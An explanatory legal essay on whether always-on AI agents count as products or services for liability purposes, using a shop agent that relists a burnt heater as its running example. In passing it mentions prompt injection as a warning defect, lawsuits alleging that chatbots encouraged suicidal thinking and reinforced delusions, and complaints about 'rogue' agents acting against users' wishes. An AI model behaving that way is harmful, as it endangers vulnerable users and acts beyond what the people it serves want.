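# Liability for continuously operating AI agents: product or service?

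## Always-on AI agents and the basic rules of liability

A continuously operating agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over long periods, acting through software tools and accounts without a new human instruction for each step. Companies now sell such agents for answering customers, running online shops and sorting email. When an agent causes harm, a court in the United States or the European Union can treat it as a product and ask whether it was defective, or treat it as a service and ask whether the company behind it was careless. These are separate bodies of law, and the choice between them affects what an injured person must prove and which companies must pay. The choice is awkward for software that runs on its provider's own computers and changes while it runs.

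### What sets these agents apart

Definitions of "agent" differ. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 30 widely used agents and required each to have four properties: making consequential decisions without continuous input from the user, pursuing a high-level goal through several steps (in practice, at least three tool calls of its own), changing things in its environment, and coping with vague instructions across a range of tasks. None of these concerns how long the agent runs. An agent that books one flight and then stops can have all four, so continuous operation is an additional property.

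The machinery that keeps an agent running can be quite simple. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) reports a two-week laboratory trial of agents built with OpenClaw, an open-source framework. Every 30 minutes, the framework prompts the language model to work through a checklist. If nothing needs attention, the model goes idle again; otherwise it may reply to an email or run a script. The agent's memory and operating instructions are stored in files that it can rewrite. In the trial, which took place in early 2026, scheduled tasks often failed to start and the agents mostly waited for people to direct them. By September, Amazon was offering a similar kind of agent commercially. Its Seller Assistant now runs workflows that monitor stock and prices and respond to changes while the seller is logged out (Westmoreland, 2026, *Amazon gives sellers an even smarter Seller Assistant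 and a new plugin*).

Several features of these systems matter to a court, and the most basic is that they take actions themselves. Staufer and colleagues note that a chatbot usually does harm through a person who reads its answer and acts on it, whereas an agent can do harm directly. When it does, the company being sued can't blame a reader for acting on the output.

An agent also needs credentials, such as passwords, access tokens and permission to spend money. Shapira and colleagues gave their agents email accounts and the ability to run any command on their machines, in some cases with administrator rights. Someone decides to grant that access, and a court can ask whether the decision was sensible.

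Google's *Introducing Gemini Spark* (2026) describes a personal agent that runs on Google's cloud and keeps working when the customer's laptop is closed. The customer of a hosted agent like this never holds a copy of it, and the provider can change it overnight. Product liability law, by contrast, developed around goods that left the factory in a fixed state.

Finally, nobody reviews each step. Staufer and colleagues found six business platforms whose agents, once deployed, start work when an email arrives or a database changes, with no human involvement in the task itself. Some providers still require approval for the riskiest steps. Google, for example, designed Spark to ask before it spends money or sends an email. But the legal paper *How to Count AIs* (2026) predicts that agents will run longer and be monitored less closely.

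### Developer, deployer and user

An online shop might use an agent to handle orders and refunds around the clock, including when a buyer writes at two in the morning that the wrong item has arrived. *Amazon Connect Customer aims to fix complex problems now* (Wheatley, 2026) describes an Amazon Web Services tool, announced in November 2026, that can handle such a complaint from start to finish. The agent verifies the order, confirms the mistake, generates a return address and issues the refund. It refers the case to a person only if the sum exceeds a limit set by the company or the case needs human judgment.

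The developer is the company that trains the model or builds the agent, and these may be separate companies. Amazon built Seller Assistant on Anthropic's Claude models, so Anthropic is the model's developer and Amazon is the agent's. The deployer is the business that puts the agent to work and gives it access to systems (in this example, the shop). The user for a given task is the person who requested it, whether that is a buyer who wants a refund or the shop's owner who wants some stock repriced. The agent can also harm someone who is not its developer, deployer or user.

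Staufer and colleagues call an agent of this kind a "joint product" of the platform and the business that configures it. The platform cannot foresee every setting in which businesses will use the agent, and a business cannot inspect the underlying model. An injured person therefore faces at least two companies, each with only part of the relevant information. The person cannot sue the agent itself because, as *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) notes, legal systems do not recognize AI software as a legal actor and instead assign liability to developers, deployers or operators.

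### Negligence and the Hand formula

Negligence is the default rule of tort law, the law of civil wrongs outside contract. A claimant must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused them harm. Herbosch (2025) writes in *Liability for AI Agents* that software developers generally have a duty to make their software reliable and to give adequate instructions. A deployer's duty depends on its relationship to the victim, such as that of doctor to patient, although everyone must take reasonable care when their conduct creates a risk of physical harm. According to Herbosch, using an AI agent does not raise the standard of care.

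Most disputes are about breach, and the best-known way of thinking about it comes from a shipping case. In January 1944 the barge *Anna C*, loaded with flour, broke loose from a Manhattan pier while a tug's crew was shifting boats, and sank. The man whose job was to mind her had gone ashore. The court had to decide whether the barge's owner was partly to blame for leaving her unattended, and Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, put the question as algebra. Let P be the probability of the accident, L the loss if it happens and B the burden of a precaution against it. Leaving out the precaution is careless when

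B < P × L

Hand concluded that the owner should have had someone aboard during working hours, which reduced what the owner could recover.

Suppose the shop's agent also puts returned goods back on sale. A buyer returns a faulty heater, the agent relists it, and the next buyer's kitchen burns. If the chance of such a fire is 2% a year and the loss would be $500,000, the expected loss is $10,000 a year. To decide whether the shop should have taken a precaution, P in P × L should be the amount by which the precaution reduces the chance of a fire. Paying an employee to inspect returned electrical goods costs, say, $4,000 a year. If inspection would prevent nearly all of these fires, the shop is careless to go without it. If inspection would catch only three in ten faulty heaters, it would save $3,000 a year in expected losses, and the shop may reasonably skip it.

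Real cases seldom come with such precise figures. Herbosch points out that no single measure captures how accurate an AI system is, and that some errors do more harm than others. A medical tool that misses a tumor, for example, does far more damage than one that raises a false alarm. He also stresses that the law does not require perfection, since at some point further training costs more than it saves. Continuous operation, however, is a reason for more precaution, because P has to reflect how often the agent acts. An agent that makes a dangerous mistake once in 100,000 actions will make one about every hundred days if it takes 1,000 actions a day.

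### Strict product liability

Strict product liability makes a company pay for harm caused by a defective product even if the company was careful. According to Herbosch, the claimant must show that the thing is a product, that the defendant sold it, and that in its unaltered state it caused damage because of a defect. Several of these elements are hard to establish for a hosted agent. A provider that runs the agent on its own servers may not have sold anything, and "unaltered" is hard to apply to software that its maker keeps updating. Herbosch thinks the argument for calling an agent a service is strongest where the manufacturer runs it and charges for the output. He still expects courts to accept AI agents as products, and in 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a product liability claim over a chatbot to proceed.

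American law sorts product defects into three kinds. The usual reference is the Restatement (Third) of Torts, a summary of case law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars. Courts often follow the Institute's texts but are not required to.

- A manufacturing defect is a departure from the intended design, as when one bottle in a million has a crack. Copies of software are normally identical, so this is rare for agents, though an update that got corrupted on one shop's installation would qualify. Herbosch argues that inadequate training data should count as well. That would matter a good deal, because for this kind of defect the maker's care is no defense.
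- A design defect is a flaw in how every unit was conceived. An agent with no upper limit on refunds might have one.
- A warning defect is a failure to tell people about a risk or how to avoid it. A developer might not have told the shop that the agent can fall for instructions hidden in a customer's message, an attack known as prompt injection.

Most of the argument is about design defects, for which courts use two tests. Under the consumer-expectations test, from the earlier Restatement (Second), a design is defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. Many courts have found this test too vague for complicated products, and it is unclear what an ordinary shopkeeper would expect of an agent that receives conflicting instructions.

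The risk-utility test weighs the dangers of a design against the cost of making it safer. FindLaw's *U.S. Product Liability Law Undergoes Revisions* explains that, under the Restatement (Third), a design is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risks and omitting it makes the product not reasonably safe. In most cases, the claimant must identify that alternative and show that it was available at the time of sale. The great majority of courts use some form of risk-utility balancing, according to the law-journal article *Restatement Third, Torts*. Pennsylvania's supreme court declined to adopt the Restatement (Third) in *Tincher v. Omega Flex* and lets claimants rely on either the consumer-expectations test or the risk-utility test.

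### Why a "strict" design claim looks like negligence

Suppose the claimant in the heater example sues the developer over the agent's design. The proposed alternative is an agent that reads the buyer's reason for returning an item and refuses to relist anything that "smelled of burning". Building this check costs $50,000, or $50 a shop when spread over 1,000 shops. If it stops three fires in ten, it saves each shop's customers $3,000 a year in expected losses, which is more than the check costs, so the design without it is defective.

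This is the Hand formula again, with the cost of the safer design as B. A claimant who sued the same developer for negligence would make the same comparison and usually get the same answer. *Restatement Third, Torts* describes risk-utility as the test traditionally associated with negligence. Lawyers at Epstein Becker Green also wrote in April 2026 that design and warning claims can depend on whether the companies behind the product acted unreasonably.

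Some differences remain. In a design case the court examines the product, so a developer with an exemplary testing program can still lose if a feasible safer design existed. A company that only resold the product can also be liable, even if it could not have found the flaw. But most American design cases still involve an argument about reasonableness, so the word "strict" fits liability for manufacturing defects much better.

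### Where the line between products and services came from

Strict product liability took its modern form in California, after a piece of wood flew out of William Greenman's power tool and struck him. Traynor (1963), in *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products, Inc*, held that a manufacturer is liable when it markets an article knowing that buyers will not inspect it for defects and a defect then injures someone. The American Law Institute wrote a similar rule into section 402A of the Restatement (Second) in 1965, and a 1985 European directive introduced liability without fault for defective goods in what is now the EU. Services remained subject to negligence rules. The reasons for strict liability, as Herbosch quotes them from the later Restatement, are that the manufacturer created the risk and took the profit, and that an injured person would struggle to trace a defect through the supply chain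 and prove who was careless. Someone hurt by a bad electrician needs that help less, because they know who did the work and can ask what he did. A shop that subscribes to an agent also knows who provides it, but can see what went wrong inside no better than Greenman could with his power tool, so the old distinction between products and services fits these systems badly.

### What turns on the label

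Classifying an AI agent as a product or a service first changes the evidence a jury considers. According to Epstein Becker Green, a jury in a product case may look at what the developer trained the AI to optimize and which safeguards it built or left out. In a service case, the jury looks at how people and organizations behaved, often against the standards of a profession such as law or medicine. The firm considers the service framing better for defendants. That advantage is probably smaller than it sounds for American design claims, because the two inquiries overlap so much, but it is larger for manufacturing defects.

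Whether an agent is classed as a product or a service also determines which companies a claimant can hold liable. In *Vandermark v. Ford Motor Co.* (1964), a case about a new car that crashed, Ford objected that the car had passed through other dealers and that the last one had removed its power steering unit before the sale. The Supreme Court of California held that a manufacturer cannot escape strict liability by leaving final inspection and adjustment to its dealers, and that the dealer was strictly liable as well. Applied to agents, this rule would make it hard for a developer to avoid liability by blaming the reseller who did the final configuration. In negligence, by contrast, the claimant must show that each company owed them a duty and was itself careless.

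The remaining difference is how far a contract can limit liability. The dealer in *Vandermark* had limited its liability in the sales contract, but the court held that this did not defeat a strict liability claim for personal injury. The current EU directive on defective products likewise forbids a company to exclude its liability to the injured person by contract. Negligence claims are easier to waive. American courts often enforce a clear waiver between two businesses, though usually not for gross negligence, so a shop that clicked through its provider's terms may have given up most of its claim. Those terms do not bind the buyer whose kitchen burned, because she never agreed to them.

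## When US courts treat software as a product

American law has no general rule on whether software is a product. Liability for injuries is mostly a matter of state law, so a ruling in one state can persuade judges in another but does not bind them. Most of the rulings also come early, on a motion to dismiss, when the judge assumes that the claimant's allegations are true and asks whether the law would then provide a remedy. The most important ruling for AI is *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), in which the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida let a product liability claim over a chatbot go forward. The judge relied on older cases about games, social networks and apps, part of a line that begins with a case about a book on mushrooms. A court faced with a continuously operating agent would probably work through the same cases.

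### Tangible things and ideas

Courts usually start with section 19(a) of the Restatement (Third), which defines a product as "tangible personal property distributed commercially for use or consumption". Other things, such as electricity and real estate, count if their distribution and use are sufficiently similar to those of tangible property. An agent running on its provider's servers is not tangible, so it can qualify only by analogy.

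Some states, including Florida, still use section 402A of the older Restatement, which gives examples of products (a car, a water heater, a chair) but no definition. The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida explained that the state's supreme court considers the purpose of strict liability, and decisions elsewhere, before it applies the doctrine to something new. In 1976 the supreme court allowed injured bystanders to bring strict liability claims, and in 1994 it applied the doctrine to companies that lease out goods. The leasing decision should help someone harmed by a subscription agent, because it allows a company to be held strictly liable without having sold anything outright.

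Even a tangible object may fall outside the rule if the harm came from the ideas in it. The leading case is *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Two people picked and ate wild mushrooms after consulting *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms*, became so ill that both needed liver transplants, and sued the publisher. The court held that the physical book was a product but its contents were not. It reasoned that product liability law had developed around tangible things and that strict liability for ideas would make people afraid to publish them. The negligence claim also failed, because a publisher has no duty to check that its books are accurate.

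Jeppesen, which makes charts for pilots landing by instruments, lost a series of cases in which courts treated its charts as products. In *Aetna Casualty v. Jeppesen* (1981), every number on the chart was correct. But the chart showed the approach to Las Vegas from above and from the side in two drawings that appeared to share a scale, though one covered 15 miles and the other 3. The Ninth Circuit upheld the finding that this was a defect. In *Brocklesby v. United States* (1985), Jeppesen was liable even though it had faithfully reproduced a flawed landing procedure issued by the government.

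The *Winter* judges had to distinguish a chart from an encyclopedia. They compared the chart to a compass, since both are technical tools, and the encyclopedia to a book about how to use a compass. They also suggested, without deciding the point, that software might count as a product when it fails to produce the result it was designed to produce.

Later courts have mostly applied the exclusion for ideas to entertainment. In *James v. Meow Media* (2002), the families of students killed by a 14-year-old at a Kentucky high school sued companies behind video games, a film and websites that he had seen. The Sixth Circuit held that the ideas a cassette conveys are not products, though the cassette may be one.

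*Rodgers v. Christie* (2020) involved a tool closer to modern AI. New Jersey's courts used a scoring tool called the Public Safety Assessment to help decide which defendants to release before trial. A man released this way allegedly murdered Christian Rodgers a few days later, and Rodgers's mother sued the foundation that developed the tool. The Third Circuit held that the tool was not a product under New Jersey law because nobody distributed it commercially and because it provided information and recommendations, which the Restatement does not treat as products.

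The difference between a chart and an encyclopedia is hard to define exactly, since a person reads both and then acts, but it probably lies in how much judgment the reader is expected to use. A pilot descending through cloud follows the chart more or less mechanically, whereas a judge who receives a risk score still has to decide whether to release the defendant. If so, the argument for calling software a product gets stronger as people use less judgment, and an agent that relists a returned heater by itself leaves no room for human judgment. The free speech concern is also much weaker here, because a command to a shop's inventory system doesn't communicate an idea to anybody. *Rodgers* is only a partial obstacle, since a company that sells subscriptions to an agent is distributing it commercially.

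### Platforms that provide a service

A company can instead argue that it provides a service. For decades, software was normally seen as a service, and lawyers handled most disputes under the contract the customer had accepted (McWaters and Stubblefield, 2026, *AI-Based Technologies and Products Liability Law*). This traditional view still makes it unclear whether strict liability will apply to language models, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots*, a March 2026 article from the University of Minnesota's law journals.

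Many of the modern service cases involve online marketplaces. In *Eberhart v. Amazon* (2018), a man bought a glass coffee maker from an outside seller on Amazon's website, and it shattered and injured him. A federal court in New York held that Amazon was not part of the chain of distribution, because it had never owned the coffee maker, and was better described as a provider of services. But in *Bolger v. Amazon* (2020), a California appeals court held Amazon strictly liable for a laptop battery from an outside seller, because Amazon had stored it, taken the payment and shipped it.

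In *Jackson v. Airbnb* (2022), a federal court in California applied similar reasoning to the platform itself. The claimants sued over harm at a home booked through Airbnb, and the court considered the platform closer to a service than to a product. A California state court reached the same conclusion about Facebook in *Jacobs v. Meta* (2023) because Facebook connects its users. But that court left open whether the recommendation algorithm or the news feed might be a product if considered separately.

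These cases are not very close to the typical agent case, because Amazon and Airbnb were intermediaries and the immediate danger came from someone else's coffee maker or property. When an agent relists a dangerous heater, the provider's own software takes the harmful step. *Eberhart* fits better where an agent buys something defective on a customer's behalf. If a shopping agent orders a toaster that catches fire, the agent's provider can argue that it never owned the toaster and only helped with the purchase.

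An agent's provider would do better to raise Herbosch's point that it runs the system itself and charges for the output. None of the marketplace cases tested that argument. It has some force for work that people do, but much less for code that behaves identically for every customer.

### Judging each feature separately

Many courts now analyze a platform feature by feature instead of classifying the whole platform as a product or a service. They ask which feature allegedly caused the harm, and whether the complaint about it concerns a design choice or the ideas people expressed.

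The approach draws heavily on *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021). Snapchat, a messaging app, had a filter that let users record their speed on a photo or video. Three young men in Wisconsin died when their car ran off the road at more than 100 miles an hour, shortly after one of them had opened the filter. Their parents said that many users believed the app would reward them for passing 100, and that Snap knew it. Snap relied on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects websites from liability for what other people post. The Ninth Circuit rejected this defense because the parents were complaining about how Snap had designed its app, and Snap could have fixed the problem without monitoring users' messages. The court ruled only on Section 230, and the parents had sued for negligent design, although lawyers often cite *Lemmon* as a product liability precedent.

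In November 2023, the federal judge overseeing the nationwide social media litigation extended the feature-by-feature method to strict liability. Families and school districts had sued Meta, Google and others over harm to young users. The judge asked whether each feature was "analogizable to tangible personal property" or "akin to ideas, content, and free expression", rather than classifying the platforms as wholly products or wholly services. She allowed claims about weak age checks and missing parental controls to proceed as product claims.

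Courts have also applied the distinction to ride-hailing apps. In *Brookes v. Lyft* (2022), a claimant hit by a Lyft driver blamed the app for distracting the driver. A Florida trial court held that the app was a product because the alleged defect was in the app itself and had nothing to do with ideas expressed in it. That ruling came at summary judgment, after the parties could gather evidence, so it is firmer than most. By contrast, in *Argast v. Uber Technologies Inc* (2023), a California judge tentatively held only that alleging that the Uber app was a product was enough for the claim to proceed. The claimant would still have to prove it later.

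*Garcia* carried this reasoning over to AI. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, started using Character A.I. in April 2023. The app lets people talk to chatbots that play fictional characters, and he became attached to ones based on *Game of Thrones*. He died by suicide in February 2024. Garcia sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google, which had close business ties to the company. The defendants argued that the app was a service.

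The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida separated her allegations about content, such as the sexual conversations and the characters' remarks about suicide, from those about design. The design allegations were that the app didn't confirm users' ages, lacked a proper way to report problems, didn't let users exclude indecent content, and made its characters imitate human mannerisms. The judge held that the app was a product only insofar as the claims arose from defects in the app rather than from ideas or expressions within it. In her view, the harmful conversations were "only possible because of the alleged design defects".

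That last step is the weakest part of the ruling. On a social network, users write the posts and the company builds the app, so content and design can be separated fairly easily. A chatbot's developer is responsible for both. Almost any harmful answer is possible only because of some design choice, such as a gap in the training data or a missing filter. If a court accepted every link of this kind, little would remain of the exclusion for ideas. The judge counted the chatbot's mannerisms as design, for example, but users encounter them as content, in words such as "Uhm" and "Heh".

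*Garcia* also decided less than some news reports implied. The judge was ruling on a motion to dismiss, so she took the mother's account as true and did not decide whether the app was defective or had caused the death. She dismissed only the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress and let the others continue. In July 2025 she refused to let the defendants appeal immediately. The parties settled confidentially in early 2026, before any trial, so no appeals court reviewed her reasoning and no other court has to follow it. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, Goldman thought early wins like this might be giving claimants false hope. Still, the ruling has changed how lawyers describe the question. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026), a practitioner guide, describes the courts in *Garcia* and the federal social media decision as rejecting blanket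 defenses and asking whether a design behaves like something product law already regulates.

Companies can also raise defenses based on speech. Character Technologies argued that the First Amendment protected its chatbot's output. The judge let the company rely on its users' right to receive speech, but was not prepared to hold at that stage that the output was speech, because the defendants had not explained why words strung together by a language model should qualify. Section 230 still blocks claims that really concern other people's content. A federal judge in California relied on it to dismiss, for the time being, a suit over fraudulent cryptocurrency apps in Google's app store, as Law360 reported in *Google Beats Suit Over 'Pig Butchering' App Scams, For Now*. It has been less useful against complaints about a company's own features. In February 2026 a California state judge tentatively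 refused to apply it to allegedly addictive features of TikTok, according to Bloomberg Law's *California's TikTok Child Addiction Suit Gets Boost From Judge* (2026). An agent's provider would probably struggle with either defense if the agent had paid the wrong person or deleted a database, because that action expresses no idea and no outsider posted it. The defenses would be stronger if the agent had only passed on what somebody else wrote.

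### *K.G.M. v. Meta*

The best-known jury verdict in this area was based on negligence, although it is often described as a product liability win. On March 25, 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google's YouTube liable for harming K.G.M., a 20-year-old woman who said the design of Instagram and YouTube had made her addicted to them as a child.

The Los Angeles County Superior Court's *Verdict Form — Meta* (2026) begins with the question "Was Meta negligent in the design or operation of Instagram?" The next question is whether that negligence was a substantial factor in harming K.G.M. The remaining questions, on warnings, are whether Meta knew or should have known that Instagram was likely to be dangerous to minors, whether it should have known that users wouldn't realize this, and whether a reasonable platform designer or operator would have warned them. The jurors answered yes to every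 question. No question addressed whether Instagram was a product, whether it was defective, or whether it was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect.

An earlier ruling explains why. K.G.M.'s case was one of many that California had coordinated before a single judge. In October 2023 that judge held, in a passage that McWaters and Stubblefield quote, that social media platforms "are not 'products' for purposes of product liability claims", but that the claimants had adequately pleaded negligence. That ruling removed strict liability from the case long before trial. A month later, the federal judge handling the parallel litigation reached a different conclusion about many of the same platforms, so a claimant's choice of court can matter as much as what the software does.

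Hollingsworth (2026), a law firm that defends companies in product cases, described the March verdicts as part of a wider willingness to apply design defect, failure to warn and strict liability to digital products. The reference to strict liability is misleading for *K.G.M.*, and the other large verdict that month did not rest on strict liability either. In that case, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for violating consumer-protection law, as Crowell & Moring noted in *Landmark Verdicts Against Meta and YouTube Signal New Era* (2026).

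The jury awarded K.G.M. $3 million in compensation, plus punitive damages of $2.1 million against Meta and $900,000 against YouTube, for a total of $6 million, according to Law360's *Jury Returns Verdict Of $6M In 'Addiction' Trial Against Meta, YouTube* (2026). The jurors assigned 70% of the responsibility to Meta and 30% to YouTube, and voted ten to two on every question, Good Morning America (2026) reported. Including punitive damages, Meta's total was therefore $4.2 million and YouTube's was $1.8 million. To award punitive damages, the jurors had to find clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud, and they did so for both companies (*Verdict Form — Compensatory Damages and Claim of Punitive Conduct*).

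The verdict may not be final, as Hollingsworth still expected appeals in the summer of 2026. A jury verdict sets no precedent, although it influences what later claimants demand and what companies offer. The federal litigation, where strict liability claims have survived, would have been a better test of product status, but the case due to go to trial first, on June 15, 2026, was resolved days beforehand.

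The phrase "design or operation" on the verdict form matters for agents because it lets a jury consider both how a company built its system and how it ran it, without first deciding whether the system was a product. A claimant with good evidence of carelessness may therefore not need to win the argument over classification.

### The ChatGPT cases

Claimants have since used many of the same theories against OpenAI. The most prominent suit is *Raine v. OpenAI, Inc*, in which the parents of a 16-year-old allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts and gave him information about methods. Their amended complaint includes both strict liability and negligence claims for defective design and failure to warn. On design, the parents rely on the consumer-expectations test.

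These claims against OpenAI have not gone to trial. As of early 2026, the court hearing *Raine* had not resolved duty, defect or causation, according to Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*. On February 3, 2026, a San Francisco judge ordered that *Raine* and similar suits be coordinated. The National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) counts twelve suits, with allegations that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thinking and worsened users' mental health. Four more suits filed in San Francisco in October will probably join them, according to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026).

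The California Superior Court's order (2026) titles the proceeding *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*. McWaters and Stubblefield take the title as further evidence that courts are willing to accept product liability arguments against AI companies. They read too much into it, because the order dealt with which judge should handle the cases, and a title does not decide a contested legal question. Coordinating the cases could still matter later, because one ruling on whether ChatGPT is a product would affect all of them.

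Other orders from 2026 also leave the question open. In *Lyons v. OpenAI*, the estate of a man who killed his mother and then himself is suing in federal court, while a separate case over the mother's death proceeds in state court. On April 13, the federal judge refused to pause or dismiss the federal case in favor of the state one because he doubted that the state case would resolve everything, the Daily Journal reported in *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). Both cases include strict liability claims, but the judge's order was about which court should go first.

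OpenAI has asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss three suits over the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, arguing in part that ChatGPT cannot be considered a product, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. In May 2026, Google made a related argument in a father's suit over his son's suicide, saying that a chatbot's "dynamic outputs" are not suitable targets for product liability, as Mealey's reported in *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026). Google's argument is the most likely to reappear in a case about an agent, because an agent also generates its commands afresh each time. But it seems weaker than it looks, because a car's braking system also responds differently to every road, and the carmaker still designed it.

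State governments have brought a different kind of claim. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states (Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia) filed separate but coordinated suits on October 14. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the eight suits mainly accuse OpenAI of advertising ChatGPT as safe when it was harmful, and of collecting children's data without proper consent. These remain allegations. The states could also win on deception without any court deciding that ChatGPT is a product under tort law, so their suits may never produce the ruling that injured people are waiting for. Congress could decide the question itself by passing the AI LEAD Act, a bill that would classify AI systems as products.

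### Applying the tests to an agent

No US court appears to have ruled yet on whether an agent that acts without step-by-step instruction is a product. *Garcia* and the ChatGPT injury cases are about conversations, and a person, not the software, took the final harmful step. Agents have begun to appear in litigation, but in other roles. The October suits mention "rogue" agents that commit computer crimes or act against the user's wishes, and Iowa has a separate count over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents, as Bernard and Hendrix note. *Amazon v. Perplexity*, over a shopping agent's access to customers' accounts, and *Nippon Life v. OpenAI*, over ChatGPT's help with a user's legal filings, are not about defective products.

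A court that follows the feature-by-feature approach would probably classify each of an agent's functions separately, and could find that some functions involved in the same incident are products and others are not. The online shop with the returned heater shows how this might work.

Suppose first that the agent only gives advice. It tells the shop's owner that the heater is safe to resell, and she puts it back on sale. This resembles *Winter* or *Rodgers* because the software made a recommendation and a person made the decision. A strict liability claim over the bad advice itself would probably fail. The claimant could still challenge a feature of the software other than the advice, as Garcia did. One example is a display that shows "safe to resell" in green whether or not the agent has read the buyer's complaint, which resembles the misleading scale on Jeppesen's chart. Other areas of law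 may also apply to the words themselves. In July 2026 a Delaware judge let the activist Robby Starbuck continue a defamation suit over false statements Google's chatbot made about him (Claims Journal, 2026).

The argument for treating the agent as a product is strongest when it relists the heater itself. The agent is working as a tool, no reader exercises judgment, and the shop's complaint is the one the *Winter* judges had in mind when they mentioned software that fails to yield its intended result. A provider might reply that the mistake came from bad information, such as a supplier's database that listed the heater as sound. *Brocklesby* suggests that this reply won't always work, since Jeppesen was liable for a chart that reproduced the government's error. Identifying the defect remains difficult. If the agent had no check for returned electrical goods, the claimant can point to a missing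 feature. If it had one and the model simply misread "smelled of burning", the claimant has to persuade the court that this one poor decision reveals a flaw in the design, since not every mistake does.

Permission defaults are easier to classify. If a developer ships the agent with the power to relist any item or issue refunds of any size unless the shop turns that power off, the default is clearly a design choice. It is the same for every customer, it is set before the agent generates any text, and it resembles the missing age check in *Garcia*. The developer can hardly argue that the setting expresses an idea. But if the default was a sensible limit and the shop removed it, the claim is mostly about the shop's own conduct, and negligence is the natural way to judge it.

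A monitoring failure can be treated as a flaw in a product or in a service. If the provider sells the agent with no means of noticing that it has relisted forty burnt heaters in a night, a court could treat the missing alarm as a design defect. If the alarm went off and the provider's staff ignored it until Monday, the complaint is about how people performed a service, and the jury would face something close to the question in *K.G.M.* about negligent operation. Providers can also cut off a user's access after a sale, which a toolmaker cannot do. In April 2026 a San Francisco judge ordered OpenAI to keep a user's account locked after his former girlfriend said that he had used ChatGPT to harass her, as Bloomberg Law reported in *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). The order depended on OpenAI's continuing control over access, but it was temporary and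 did not address whether ChatGPT is a product.

The owner of the burnt kitchen will not know at first which of these things happened, because the relevant logs belong to the provider and the shop. She may not see them until well into the lawsuit, so she would be wise to plead both strict liability and negligence, as the Raines did.

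## Claims that an agent's provider was careless

Her negligence claim would probably name the agent's provider, the company that hosts the agent and often also built it. Many claimants may have no better option than negligence. According to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), law professor Ryan Calo thinks courts that see AI as socially useful are unlikely to impose strict liability on its makers. Claimants would then have to show that a company was careless in how it tested, released, monitored or safeguarded its system.

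There are few precedents for claims that an agent's provider was careless. Even in health care, there is little case law on the duty of care or causation for AI tools, according to HLC's *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks*.

### Duties to customers and strangers

The provider's duties to the shop come mainly from their contract. The woman who bought the heater has no contract with the provider, so she must rely on the general duty of care owed by anyone who creates a risk of physical harm (section 7 of the Restatement (Third)'s volume on physical and emotional harm). Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, object that this rule was designed for people and does not account for software that creates risks independently. Their objection matters less than it seems because she can rely on a duty owed by the provider, a company that chose to run a system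 that puts goods on sale.

Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI, in litigation over the Florida State University shooting, denies owing a duty to strangers and argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn. This defense relies on an old rule that nobody has to protect a stranger from someone else's crime unless they have a special relationship with the stranger or the criminal. California's supreme court found such a relationship in *Tarasoff v. Regents* (1976), between a therapist and a patient who had told him he would kill a woman. The rule could help a provider whose customer used an agent to commit fraud, but it would offer little help to a provider whose own system relisted a burnt heater, because no one else committed a crime.

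A company that only sells a product may owe very little after the sale. In Tennessee, a man collapsed after a cycling class at a church's fitness center and later died. The people helping him did not use the center's defibrillator because they thought he was having a seizure. The state's supreme court held that the company that sold the defibrillator had no duty to the church or the victim, according to Tennessee Courts' *Tennessee Supreme Court Rules AED Seller Had No Duty to Church*. The provider of a hosted agent has a weaker defense because it is still operating the agent when the harm happens.

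### Duties that come from running the agent

Operating or monitoring an agent can create a duty the provider would not otherwise have. Section 324A of the Restatement (Second) covers a company that takes on a service it should recognize as necessary to protect other people. The company must perform the service with reasonable care if carelessness would increase the risk, if it has taken over a duty its customer owed, or if someone relies on the service. Lawyers call this a voluntary undertaking, but the rule also covers paid work. It applies only to physical harm.

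Suppose the provider tells shops that it watches for dangerous listings and pauses any agent that makes one, so the shop stops checking listings itself. If the provider's staff then ignore an alarm about the heater, the buyer can argue that the shop relied on the monitoring and that she was hurt as a result.

Alabama's supreme court applied a similar rule in *Lance v. Ramanauskas* (1999), which is quoted at length in FindLaw's copy of *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation*. A vending machine at a motel had electrocuted a child. The distributor had agreed with the motel to keep the machine safe, and the court held that someone who takes on a duty by contract also owes it to people outside the contract whom a breach could foreseeably injure. A provider that promises a shop to keep an agent within safe limits could owe the same duty to the shop's customers.

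This need not discourage providers from monitoring, because the duty extends only as far as the undertaking. A provider that scans for spam, for example, has not promised to look for burnt heaters. Choosing not to monitor also leaves the provider's general duty of care in place, and the failure to monitor may itself be careless.

### *Sampson v. HeartWise*

A contract can also limit what a provider has undertaken. In August 2015 Joshua Sampson, aged 29, went to a clinic in Albertville, Alabama, because his father had died of a congenital heart defect. The clinic licensed a screening program from HeartWise. Clinic staff ran the tests and sent the data to HeartWise, whose employees entered them into software that marked each result normal or abnormal. Sampson's heart ultrasound came back normal, and a nurse practitioner told him, in effect, that he was healthy. He died 17 days later of a congenital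 heart condition.

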